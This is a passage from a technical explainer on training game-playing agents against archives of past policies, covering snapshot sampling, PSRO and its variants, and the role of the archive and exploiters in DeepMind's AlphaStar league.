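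Scores never rise under this rule, so if the learner forgets how to beat an old version, that version becomes more likely again only as the learner lowers the others' scores by beating them. The spread of probabilities also shows how fast the learner is improving. Early in training, older versions quickly became very unlikely opponents. Later, the learner faced a much wider range of them, which OpenAI took as a sign of slower progress.

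The victory does not show how much the past versions contributed. OpenAI notes that it made many design decisions, some of them major, without fully comparing the alternatives.

### How often to save

Saving too often fills the archive with near-duplicates, while saving too rarely can miss a strategy altogether. In an extreme case, the designer saves every third version of the agent from the first section that plays rock, paper and scissors in turn. The archive then contains only rock, and the best response to it is always paper.

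Most designers save snapshots of the agent at fixed intervals. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots in games such as sumo and boxing and saved a snapshot every 2,000 updates, or 35 over a full run. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained pursuing drones and an evading drone in turn. Instead of saving at fixed intervals, they saved a policy only when its score against the other side's whole archive passed a threshold.

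A threshold keeps out policies that have barely changed, but the learner has to be scored against more opponents as the archive grows. The threshold may also exclude a policy that beats a few old opponents and loses to the rest, even though training against such a specialist could be useful.

### How many to keep and what to discard

The simplest way to limit the size of an archive is to drop the oldest snapshot. In rock-paper-scissors, this can stop fictitious play from converging. Suppose an agent starts with rock and always plays the best response to the average of its last four moves. It falls into a loop of three papers, three scissors and three rocks, and the exploitability of that average stays between 0.5 and 0.75. If the agent averages its full history instead, the exploitability of the average has fallen to 0.17 after 12 rounds.

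Heinrich and Silver found something similar in poker when they ran the exact method with a constant step size, so that each new best response shifted the average by the same fraction. Exploitability fell and then levelled off. Smaller steps led to better final results but slower early progress. Heinrich and Silver suggest that training against a small, regularly refreshed set of past strategies has much the same effect as a large constant step.

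A reservoir can limit the archive's size while still including snapshots from early in training. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) tested one in a simple fighting game where different attacks counter one another. They saved a snapshot every 614,400 steps in runs of 25 million steps, about 40 per run, and kept 16. The latest 16 would have covered only about the last 10 million steps, whereas the reservoir sampled the whole run. The learner played its current self in 80% of games and a stored snapshot in the rest. Among the stored snapshots, it more often played those with higher win rates against it, as in prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), the sampling rule from AlphaStar.

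The reservoir agents won on average against agents trained by latest-copy self-play with otherwise identical settings, across five training runs per method and 2,400 games per pairing. To estimate exploitability, McDonald and colleagues froze each final agent and trained three new opponents specifically to beat it. These opponents did about as well against both kinds of agent, with no statistically significant difference, so the experiment did not show that the archive made agents harder to exploit. Five runs could easily miss a modest effect, and training the new opponents may not have exposed every weakness. McDonald and colleagues also tuned every method only lightly and draw no firm conclusion about which is best.

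They also tested an anchor, which penalises the learner for moving away from a running average of its own past weights and needs only one extra network. The anchored agents beat the latest-copy agents in direct matches too, but they lost more often than the reservoir agents to opponents trained specifically to beat them.

None of the methods learned to regularly use the game's directional special attack, which requires holding a button for 15 steps in a row. One latest-copy variant learned it briefly and then stopped using it, but saved opponents cannot preserve a skill that the learner hardly ever discovers.

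Running many different networks at once takes a lot of graphics memory, while disk space is rarely the main limit on an archive. Rho and colleagues ran 4,096 games in parallel and could not load a separate opponent for each. They divided the games into 10 groups, gave each group one snapshot as its opponent and sampled new snapshots every 200 updates. Their final policies won or drew more than half their games against every earlier snapshot tested.

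Snapshots also need maintenance if the game changes. Dota 2 received regular updates during OpenAI's ten months of training. OpenAI measured progress against 83 fixed agents, mostly past versions of its own system, and had to keep upgrading their code. The older ones were still at a disadvantage because they had trained under different rules, so newer versions looked somewhat better than they were.

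### How strongly to favour recent snapshots

When the learner draws opponents evenly from the whole archive, it plays each new snapshot less often as the archive grows. In an archive of 1,000, the newest appears in only 0.1% of games, so the learner gets little practice against the strategies it has just developed. It may spend much of the rest of its time on opponents it always beats. Favouring recent snapshots avoids both problems but brings back the risk of cycling.

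Games against snapshots also yield less training data. Most of these systems use proximal policy optimisation, which learns from the current policy's own recent play. When the current policy plays itself, both sides can supply usable data, but a snapshot's moves are out of date. If a fifth of games are against snapshots, the learner gets up to 10% less data from the same number of games. OpenAI found that training on data more than a few versions old could slow learning severely. NFSP's best-response network avoids this problem because it uses Q-learning, which can learn from older versions' moves.

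Many designers therefore set aside a fixed share of training games for play against the agent's latest version. The share is 80% in OpenAI Five and *FootsiesGym*, 60% to 80% in the work of Rho and colleagues, and 50% in that of Gavin and Bronz. For the remaining games, Rho and colleagues sample uniformly from the older snapshots. Gavin and Bronz favour the hardest, arguing that uniform sampling wastes time on opponents that are too weak or too strong to learn from. Favouring hard opponents requires up-to-date estimates of the learner's win rate against each snapshot. McDonald and colleagues played separate evaluation games to get these estimates, while OpenAI used the results of ordinary training games.

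*ShuttleArena* compares narrow and broad sampling. For the first 3 million steps, the simulated badminton player trained mainly against six snapshots, with a strong preference for recent ones. Training then split into two branches, with five random seeds. One branch kept the same sampling, while the other used a broader mix of opponents. In that mix, 70% came from a wide range of older snapshots, with a milder preference for newer ones, 20% were recent snapshots and 10% were simple scripted players.

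Ratings from matches between frozen versions levelled off at around 3 million steps with narrow sampling, but kept rising until 5 or 6 million with broad sampling. Results varied between seeds, but the average difference was clear. In the main run, the broadly trained policy at 6 million steps won 86.5% of 1,000 rallies against its 3-million-step version. That figure fell to 54% when the simulated air drag was 20% lower than in training.

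The comparison does not isolate the effect of older snapshots, because the share of scripted opponents also rose from 5% to 10%. The ratings come from matches against other versions from the same experiment, so they measure progress relative to those versions.

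## How does the PSRO algorithm choose which past policies to train against?

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) plays the archived policies against one another and uses the results to compute the mixture of policies to train against. The archives described so far use a sampling rule fixed in advance, such as drawing snapshots evenly or favouring the ones that often win. In the standard version of PSRO, the mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game in which both sides may use only archived policies. A new policy trains against this mixture and joins the archive, and PSRO then recomputes the mixture.

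### The double oracle method

PSRO grew out of a problem in robotics. In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, looked for ways to move a robot to its goal while exposing it as little as possible to an opponent's hidden sensors. Both sides should randomise, the robot over routes and the opponent over sensor positions. This is a zero-sum matrix game with one row per route and one column per sensor placement. The matrix is very large, since two sensors and 100 possible positions give 4,950 columns, and there are usually far more routes than that.

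Best responses are easy to find, however. Given the probability of each placement, a standard path-planning algorithm finds the least visible route without listing the others. McMahan and colleagues call such a procedure an oracle. Their double oracle algorithm uses one for each side and starts both sides with a short list of strategies:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which both sides may use only the strategies on their lists. This gives an equilibrium mixture for each side.
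2. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, searching every strategy in the full game.
3. If neither best response improves on the current mixtures, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the lists and return to step 1.

When the algorithm stops, neither side can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the mixtures are a Nash equilibrium of that game. It must stop because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy, and a finite game has a finite number of them. On the robot problem, McMahan and colleagues found their oracle methods at least ten times faster than solving the whole game directly.

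Researchers in competitive evolution reached a similar idea in the same year. They built archives such as the "Nash memory" to stop evolving populations from cycling and from losing traits that would become useful again, according to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### From listed strategies to trained policies

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the double oracle method to games too large for exact best responses. For two players, PSRO works as follows:

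1. Start each player's archive with a single policy that moves at random.
2. Play every pairing of archived policies many times and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a meta-strategy for each player, which gives each archived policy a probability.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning. Before each game, draw its opponent from the other player's meta-strategy.
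5. Add the new policies to the archives, play the missing pairings and return to step 3.

The opponents stay frozen throughout step 4. The learner therefore faces a fixed problem, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can tackle it.

In rock-paper-scissors, both players can share one archive. Suppose it holds only rock, the meta-strategy is the equilibrium of the table and training finds exact best responses:

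| Round | Archive | Meta-strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, –, – | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | 0, 1, – | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | None |

In round 2, paper beats rock and nothing in the archive beats paper, so paper gets all the probability. In round 3, the table contains all three moves, so its equilibrium is that of the full game. Up to this point, PSRO has trained the same policies as an agent that trains only against its latest copy. That agent would next return to rock, whereas PSRO computes a mixture of the three policies it already has.

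The computed weights matter more in the version of the game where rock's win over scissors is worth 2. PSRO still trains paper and then scissors, but solving the final table gives the correct equilibrium, which is not an even mixture of the policies.

As with fictitious play, a designer has to deploy the mixture rather than the newest policy, which in this example is "always scissors". This means keeping every policy with a positive probability and drawing one at random before each game. Switching policies within a game would produce a different strategy that isn't guaranteed to be close to equilibrium.

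### Older methods as special cases

Lanctot and colleagues showed that several familiar training methods differ only in their meta-strategy. Suppose the archive holds K frozen policies, ordered from oldest to newest, and the last entry in each vector below is the probability of playing the learner's current version:

| Method | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Latest-copy training | (0, 0, …, 0, 1) |
| Iterated best response | (0, …, 0, 1, 0) |
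| Fictitious play | (1/K, 1/K, …, 1/K, 0) |
| Double oracle | (p₁, p₂, …, p_K, 0), where p is an equilibrium of the payoff table |

Latest-copy training is similar to iterated best response, except that the opponent changes with every update instead of staying frozen until the learner has found a best response to it. The agent that jumps from rock to paper to scissors is, strictly speaking, using iterated best response.

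Fictitious play does not use the payoff table, which is why it added paper three times in the earlier rock-paper-scissors run before adding scissors. The double oracle method adds paper only once, because the equilibrium immediately puts all the probability on paper.

An exact equilibrium also has a drawback as a training target. In round 2 of the example, the learner never meets rock. In a larger game, a policy trained this way may play badly in any situation that the equilibrium policies avoid. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried meta-strategies that give every policy some minimum probability. One was projected replicator dynamics, based on a model of selection in which policies that score above the average grow in share. If x and y are the two players' meta-strategies and A is the first player's payoff table, the share of policy k changes at the rate

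dxₖ/dt = xₖ[(Ay)ₖ − xᵀAy].

The first term in the brackets is the policy's payoff against y, and the second is the mixture's average payoff. After each step, the method raises any share below γ/(K + 1), where γ is set in advance. With nine archived policies, one learner and γ = 0.4, every policy appears in at least 4% of games.

### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot and colleagues used a laser-tag game to test how much an agent's skill depends on the particular agent it trained with. In the game, two agents move around a map, see only their surroundings and score a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The researchers trained pairs of agents by independent reinforcement learning, where each learns against the other's latest version, and repeated the training with different random seeds. They then had agents from different runs play each other.

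Their measure, joint policy correlation, compares the average reward D of agents that trained together with the average reward O of agents from separate runs. The proportional loss is

(D − O)/D.

On the smallest map, pairs of agents that had trained together scored a combined 30.44 points per game, while pairs from separate training runs scored 20.03, or 34.2% less. The training runs differed only in their random seed.

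For comparison, they trained agents with deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), a scalable version of PSRO that fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once. Each policy has a level. It trains against a mixture of policies at its own level and below, using copies that it periodically reloads from disk. The meta-strategies adjust during training, so DCH needs no payoff table, but the copies are always slightly out of date. With ten levels, the losses were:

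| Laser-tag map | Independent learning | DCH mixture | DCH highest-level policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Small 3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27% |
| Small 4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

DCH reduced the loss on every map. Playing the full mixture instead of the newest policy helped on the two smaller maps, but the newest policy alone did slightly better on the largest. The published average rewards for the middle map imply losses of 60.7% and 13.1% for the first two methods, so some of the figures for that map must be wrong, though the mixture is well ahead whichever figures are used.

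On the largest map, DCH pairs that trained together scored a little less than independent learners (18.72 points against 20.15), but DCH agents scored almost three times as much with partners they had not trained with (15.90 against 5.71). Their low loss was therefore not a result of scoring badly with everyone. Five levels worked nearly as well as ten on that map, with a loss of 15.6%, while three levels gave a loss of 24.6%.

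The rewards add up both players' points, so they measure how well two agents play together, not which agent would win. DCH also trained many more policies than independent learning did, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of varied opponents from that of extra training. In two other games, where agents collected apples or walked to a destination, independent learners lost at most 2.2% of their reward when paired with agents they had not trained with, so DCH had little room to improve on them.

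### PSRO and neural fictitious self-play in poker

Lanctot and colleagues also compared PSRO and DCH with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) in Leduc hold'em. PSRO and DCH approached equilibrium faster at first but then levelled off, and NFSP eventually reached a lower exploitability. However, PSRO and DCH won more against fixed opponents, including a random player and a strategy computed by counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker games.

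Their explanation for the first result is that NFSP learns an average action at every decision, whereas PSRO chooses a whole policy before the hand begins. Suppose good play requires bluffing a third of the time in one situation and, independently, a quarter of the time in another. PSRO's archive then needs enough policies to cover the combinations of bluffing and not bluffing, whose number grows quickly with the number of situations. Later variants of PSRO avoid this by letting players in the restricted game recombine actions from different archived policies at each decision.

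They suggest that PSRO did better against weak opponents because each of its policies had trained to exploit a mixture of imperfect players. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the designer wants a strategy that is hard to exploit or one that exploits opponents' mistakes.

### Games that force a very long archive

The double oracle method needs at most as many rounds as there are strategies, but that number can be enormous. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the method can need nearly that many rounds even when the equilibrium is very simple.

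In the bigger-number game, both players pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. Whoever picks the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1. But if the largest number in the opponent's mixture is 50, the best response is 51, since it wins 2 points against 50 and at least 1 against everything smaller. Any higher number wins only 1 point each time. The largest archived number therefore rises by at most one per round.

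Players can enter their numbers one binary digit at a time, so 20 yes-or-no choices are enough for n = 2²⁰, or about a million. A person reading the rules would pick the top number immediately. From random starting numbers, the method needs at least about 350,000 rounds on average, and each further digit doubles that figure.

Zhang and Sandholm proved exponential bounds for three kinds of zero-sum game with simple equilibria, under different assumptions:

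| Kind of game | Starting policies | Choice among tied options |
|---|---|---|
| Players cannot see the full state | Random | Any |
| Players see the full state | Random | Best responses chosen to cause delay |
| Players see the full state, and each state has only one possible history | Chosen to cause delay | Equilibria and best responses both chosen to cause delay |

The result in the last row covers the most restricted games and requires the assumptions least favourable to the method. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether the method can be this slow in such games without those assumptions. All three results assume exact best responses. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play even in very large games.

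The problem remains when another meta-strategy replaces the equilibrium. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers every rule that computes its mixture only from payoffs between archived policies. For each such rule, the paper constructs a game of any chosen size in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. A rule with access to the full game could solve some of these games in a few rounds, because finding out which additions would help requires looking at strategies outside the archive.

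### When a larger archive gives a worse strategy

Ignoring strategies outside the archive can also make the computed mixture worse from one round to the next. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate this with a game of three strategies. The following payoffs to the row player reproduce their results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
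| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the archive holds only A, an opponent can gain 1 by playing B, so exploitability is 1. The double oracle method then adds B, which beats A, so the equilibrium of the restricted game is to play B every time. But C beats B by 2, so exploitability rises to 2 and falls to 0 only when the method adds C. McAleer and colleagues extended the game to nine strategies, and exploitability rose in every round except the last.

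A designer who runs out of computing time in round 2 would be better off with the starting policy, and better still with a mixture of A and B. If a player chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, an opponent gains p by playing B and 2(1 − p) by playing C. These gains are equal at p = 2/3, which gives an exploitability of 2/3.

Anytime PSRO looks for this least exploitable mixture. Its exact version solves a game in which one side may use only strategies in its archive while the opponent may use any strategy. Each round adds a best response that the archive does not yet contain, which in this example is C. Exploitability never rises, because every mixture available in one round is still available in the next. The method still reaches equilibrium in at most as many rounds as there are strategies.

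An exact solution is infeasible in large games, so the practical version trains an opponent against the mixture while shifting the mixture's probability toward archived policies that do well against that opponent. The opponent joins the archive at the end of the round. This version has no guarantee, because the opponent is only an approximate best response. It can also get stuck if training keeps producing policies already in the archive.

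In experiments with neural networks, Anytime PSRO did about as well as PSRO in Leduc hold'em, though its results fluctuated less. It did better than PSRO in Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards simultaneously for prizes. The difference was clearest in a game where players choose positions on a hilly surface. PSRO needed about 5 million training games there just to become as hard to exploit as a randomly initialised policy.

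An algorithm that adjusts the mixture during training needs a starting mixture each time the archive grows. McAleer and colleagues start with equal probabilities. For one common adjustment method, the guarantee in *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) depends on how much probability the starting mixture gives to the policy that turns out to be best. Equal probabilities give that policy a smaller share as the archive grows, so the guarantee weakens.

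Bighashdel and colleagues report an objection to one argument for Anytime PSRO. The objection is that the best mixture an archive can support never gets worse as policies are added, whichever meta-strategy the designer used for training. In the example, standard PSRO also had A and B in its archive after the first round, and the only problem was that it played B every time. A designer could therefore train against one mixture and deploy another. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) separates these choices by having a language model write one program that chooses the training mixture and another that chooses the final one. The search favours pairs that end with low exploitability.

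### The cost of the payoff table

Finding the mixture can take more computation than training the policies. With M policies for each of N players, the full table has M^N entries. When every player adds one policy to reach M, the number of missing entries is

M^N − (M − 1)^N.

*Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four players with ten policies each. If each entry in the payoff table needs 1,000 games for a reliable average, filling the entries added in the latest round takes 3,439,000 games, whereas training a best response usually takes about 10,000. By the same calculation, two players need 19,000 games with ten policies each and 199,000 with 100 policies each.

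Some meta-strategies don't need a payoff table. An even mixture of past policies doesn't use payoffs at all, and Anytime PSRO estimates them from the games it already plays for training. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) also estimates payoffs from training games, and it trains several best responses in parallel. But as the archive grows, each opponent appears in fewer training games, so the estimates become less accurate.

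Liu and colleagues therefore limit the archive to a fixed number of policies, 30 in their main experiments, and remove one whenever adding another would exceed the limit. They fill in a rough table from the results of training games. These results are partly out of date because the learner was still improving when it played those games, but they are good enough to identify a weak policy.

To choose which policy to remove from the archive, Liu and colleagues compute an equilibrium of the payoff table and set aside every policy with a positive probability. They repeat this with the remaining policies until none are left, then remove the policy with the smallest probability in the last group. They don't simply remove the policy with the lowest average score, because a policy that loses to most others may be the only one that beats the strongest. If an archive contains rock, paper, scissors and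 a policy that loses to all three, the first three form the first group and the fourth is removed.

Across five runs per method, this approach slightly outperformed the best alternative in Leduc hold'em and did best in two-player Goofspiel. Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long in Leduc, 1.81 times in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times in three-player Goofspiel. Removing policies at random or keeping all of them gave much worse results.

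The archive's size limit has to be large enough for the game, and designers usually do not know the required size in advance. An archive limited to two policies, for example, cannot solve rock-paper-scissors, because the equilibrium requires three. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rough table also makes the final mixture harder to compute.

### Choosing more useful additions

Another way to keep the archive small is to make each new policy contribute more to it. Many PSRO variants reward the learner for differing from archived policies as well as for winning. Some count a policy as different if it beats and loses to different opponents than the archived policies do. Others compare behaviour, such as the actions the policies take in the same situations.

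A policy that gets different results from the others is not necessarily useful. In the bigger-number game, 3 and 7 get different results, but neither helps a player who needs the top number. Bighashdel and colleagues describe work from 2023 showing that variety in payoffs need not bring an archive closer to equilibrium. That work's method, PSD-PSRO, instead rewards policies that behave differently from any mixture of the archive's policies.

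Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose a more direct test in Global PSRO. In each round, the algorithm draws several mixtures of archived policies, most of them at random, and trains a response to each. To save computation, one network produces all the responses and takes the mixture as an extra input. The algorithm then estimates how exploitable the archive's best mixture would be after adding each response, and keeps the response with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the opponent it trained to make that estimate, so the archive grows by two policies each round.

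They compared the methods on Goofspiel with 13 cards, using the same total number of training steps and four runs per method. The figures are estimates of the exploitability of the best mixture each archive could support:

| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| PSD-PSRO with an even mixture | 0.341 | 0.149 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.223 | 0.191 |
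| PSRO with an equilibrium mixture | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| PSD-PSRO with an equilibrium mixture | 0.494 | 0.211 |
| PSRO with an even mixture | 0.369 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.569 | 0.366 |

Choosing training opponents by computing an equilibrium brought little benefit over drawing them evenly, as fictitious play does. The final difference of 0.037 is smaller than the reported variation between runs for the equilibrium method. Anytime PSRO was well ahead early on but finished level with standard PSRO. Rewarding diversity helped when opponents came from an even mixture and made no clear difference when they came from an equilibrium. The measure is calculated using the best possible mixture of each archive, so an even-mixture method gets credit for a strategy that a designer would still have to find before deployment.

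Global PSRO's advantage depended on how it chose among the candidates. Much of that advantage disappeared when Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained the same set of candidates but picked one at random, or when they trained only the response to the usual mixture. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, standard PSRO with an equilibrium mixture did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better, since a few policies are enough to represent nearly the whole game.

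## What did the archive contribute to the AlphaStar league?

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, trained against an archive that grew to almost 900 frozen players. In smaller test runs, playing past opponents greatly reduced forgetting but barely improved the agent's performance against a fixed set of test opponents. Larger gains came from exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents, and from a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated human players. The design still depended on the archive, because the exploiters that the main agents faced were all frozen copies stored there.

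### Twelve learners and almost 900 frozen players

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a network for each race to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. Every agent in the league began as a copy of one of these networks.

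Twelve agents then learned at the same time for 44 days. They had three roles:

| Role | Number | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy to the league | Reset to the supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents and all frozen players | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Main agents, current and past | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
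| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All frozen players | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with probability 25% |

A main agent played 35% of its games against the current main agents, the league's version of latest-copy self-play. Another 50% were against frozen players from the whole league. The last 15% were against past main exploiters and against frozen main agents that it had once beaten but could no longer beat. If no such opponents existed, it played those games as self-play instead.

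Main exploiters had the narrower job of finding weaknesses in the current main agents, even if other agents could beat them. When a main exploiter won less than 20% of its games, it could practise on older copies of the main agents, which were easier to learn from. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Resetting the exploiters returned them to the range of strategies humans use, so each new attempt could find a different weakness.

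Each agent's past copies were therefore a minority of the archive. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, a later StarCraft project at Tencent, estimate that each main agent contributed about 86 players, or one every 12 hours. On that estimate, a main agent's own past copies made up about a tenth of the archive, copies of all three main agents made up less than a third, and the rest were exploiters.

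### Prioritised fictitious self-play

To avoid wasting games on players that the learner nearly always beats, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) draws frozen player B with probability

f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where x_B is the learner's win rate against B and the sum runs over all candidates C. The function f sets the priorities, and Vinyals and colleagues used two versions:

- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p favours the opponents that the learner beats least often, and more strongly so when p is larger.
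- f_var(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents close to the learner's own level.

Suppose the archive holds three players, which the learner beats 95%, 60% and 20% of the time. The shares of games would be:

| Rule | Opponent beaten 95% of the time | Opponent beaten 60% of the time | Opponent beaten 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sampling | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| f_hard with p = 1 | 4.0% | 32.0% | 64.0% |
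| f_hard with p = 2 | 0.3% | 19.9% | 79.8% |
| f_var | 10.6% | 53.6% | 35.8% |

With p = 1, for example, the weights are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.80, which add up to 1.25, so the hardest opponent gets 0.80/1.25 = 64% of the games. The league used f_hard by default. Its weakness is that an opponent the learner never beats gets the largest weight, even if the learner gains nothing from those games. Under f_var, that opponent gets no games, so main exploiters and struggling main agents used f_var.

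The two rules differ most from even sampling when a large archive contains one rare but effective counter-strategy. Suppose the learner beats 899 players 95% of the time and one exploiter only 10% of the time. Even sampling gives that exploiter 0.1% of the games, so the learner could ignore it and still have a high average win rate. Under f_hard, the exploiter's share rises to 2% with p = 1 and 26% with p = 2. Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result, whereas fictitious self-play maximises the average result.

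Robinson's theorem does not cover PFSP, because the theorem requires equal weights on all past play. PFSP needs less information than PSRO, because it uses only the learner's own row of the payoff table.

### Past opponents compared with the latest copy

Vinyals and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered in smaller experiments that used one map and only Protoss players. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's training in the full league. The league contained only main agents, except in experiments about exploiters. In the usual setup, an agent played its latest copy in half of its games and archived players, drawn by PFSP, in the other half.

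They rated each resulting agent by Elo against a fixed group of test agents. This group included 17 "validation agents", each trained to follow a particular strategy such as an early attack with flying units, and 40 early players from the full league. They measured forgetting separately, by taking the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions and averaging this figure over training:

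| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against its own past |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, drawn evenly (FSP) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, drawn by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest copy, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Adding past opponents to self-play against the latest copy raised the agent's lowest win rate against its ancestors by 25 percentage points. It raised Elo by only 21 points, which corresponds to winning slightly more than half of games, and a gap that small could easily reverse in another training run. The archive's clear benefit in this experiment was that the agent kept its ability to beat its ancestors.

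Even the latest-copy agent did not cycle like the rock-paper-scissors agent, whose lowest win rate would be 0%. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46% over training, though that average can hide short periods in which it did much worse.

The FSP agent, which trained only against past versions of itself, ended 376 points below the agent that trained against its latest copy. Prioritising harder opponents closed only about a third of the gap. Both archive-only agents did well against their own past versions, but those versions were weak too, so the forgetting measure doesn't show how strong the agents were. The short training budget probably widened the gap, since it favours whichever method learns fastest. Vinyals and colleagues included self-play in the main agents' schedule specifically for its learning speed.

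Prioritising made little difference to forgetting, on which PFSP scored 70% and FSP 69%. However, PFSP produced an agent rated 130 Elo points higher, a stronger population and a solution that was harder to exploit.

### What the exploiters added

In StarCraft, an archive of past selves is severely limited because it contains only strategies the agent has already found. Suppose an agent has become good at fighting with ground units. Air units might be better, but they work only after a long sequence of correct decisions, and a clumsy first attempt loses to what the agent already does. None of its past versions would beat it by exploiting its neglect of air units. DeepMind reports that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents, and that it therefore added agents to expose the main agent's flaws.

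In the smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points is more than thirteen times the gain from adding the archive of past selves to latest-copy self-play.

The exploiters also improved the league as a whole, which Vinyals and colleagues measured by relative population performance. This measure treats two leagues, A and B, as the players in one large game. Each side chooses a mixture of its own agents, and the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. If P holds the win rates of A's agents against B's, and a and b are the equilibrium mixtures, A's score is

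aᵀPb.

Two equally good leagues score 50% each. Suppose instead that league A contains rock and paper, league B contains rock, paper and scissors, and a draw counts as half a win. A does best by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, and B replies with paper and scissors. A then scores 33%, because its only way to beat scissors is rock, which loses to paper. Adding scissors to A would raise its score to 50%, although scissors is no better on average than the other two.

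The league scored 6% on this measure with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added, and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. The score is for the best mixture of agents, so a designer who deploys only the newest main agent may not get the full benefit.

These gains show that an archive containing exploiters was much more useful than one containing only past main agents. Part of the difference may come from computation, because each exploiter was an additional learner. The gains don't show that exploiters could replace the archive. Main agents trained against current main agents and frozen players, so an exploiter could influence them only after the league had saved a copy of it. The archive also kept that copy available after the exploiter had been reset to the supervised agent and begun training to find another weakness.

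### The supervised agent as an anchor

The supervised agent was the common ancestor of the league. It provided the starting weights, and exploiters were reset to it. Throughout training, every agent was also penalised when its action probabilities differed from those of the supervised agent.

The smaller experiments added the human data in stages:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
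| Supervised agent, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from the supervised agent | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following build orders from human games | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data scored far below StarCraft's built-in "very easy" computer opponent, which had an Elo of 418. It faced the same mixture of latest-copy and archived opponents as the other reinforcement learning runs, so the archive did not make up for the missing human data.

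Even when training started from the supervised agent's weights, reinforcement learning with archived opponents raised Elo by only 84 points, from 936 to 1,020. Adding the penalty raised it by another 380. DeepMind attributes this to some strategies being easier to improve than others. Without a constraint, the agent concentrates on the easy ones, and the others look steadily worse because it no longer practises them. Past opponents do not prevent this as long as the favoured strategy keeps beating them.

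The best setting in the comparison of training opponents is the same 1,540-point agent, with the penalty and the human build orders already in place. The archive therefore added its small Elo gain to a system already kept close to human play, and it might have mattered more without that constraint. The experiments changed one part at a time, so they cannot show whether it would have. The penalty's gain may also be somewhat overstated, because the test agents descended from agents that imitated human players.

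### Did the full league cycle?

For the full 44-day league, Vinyals and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium among all the players saved up to each point in training. Most of the probability went to recent players. Player 40, for example, entered the equilibrium when it was created on day 20 and had dropped out five days later, when newer agents completely dominated it. If the main agents had been cycling, old players would have kept substantial probabilities, as rock does in the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors however long ago an agent first played it. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that there was little forgetting or cycling.

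Match results between all the saved players support this. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beat the next with a win rate of at least 70%. They found about 3 million cycles that involved an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. The difference remains after accounting for the smaller number of main agents. If there were 86 copies of each main agent, as estimated, about one in 40 trios containing an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with one in 14,000 trios of main agents.

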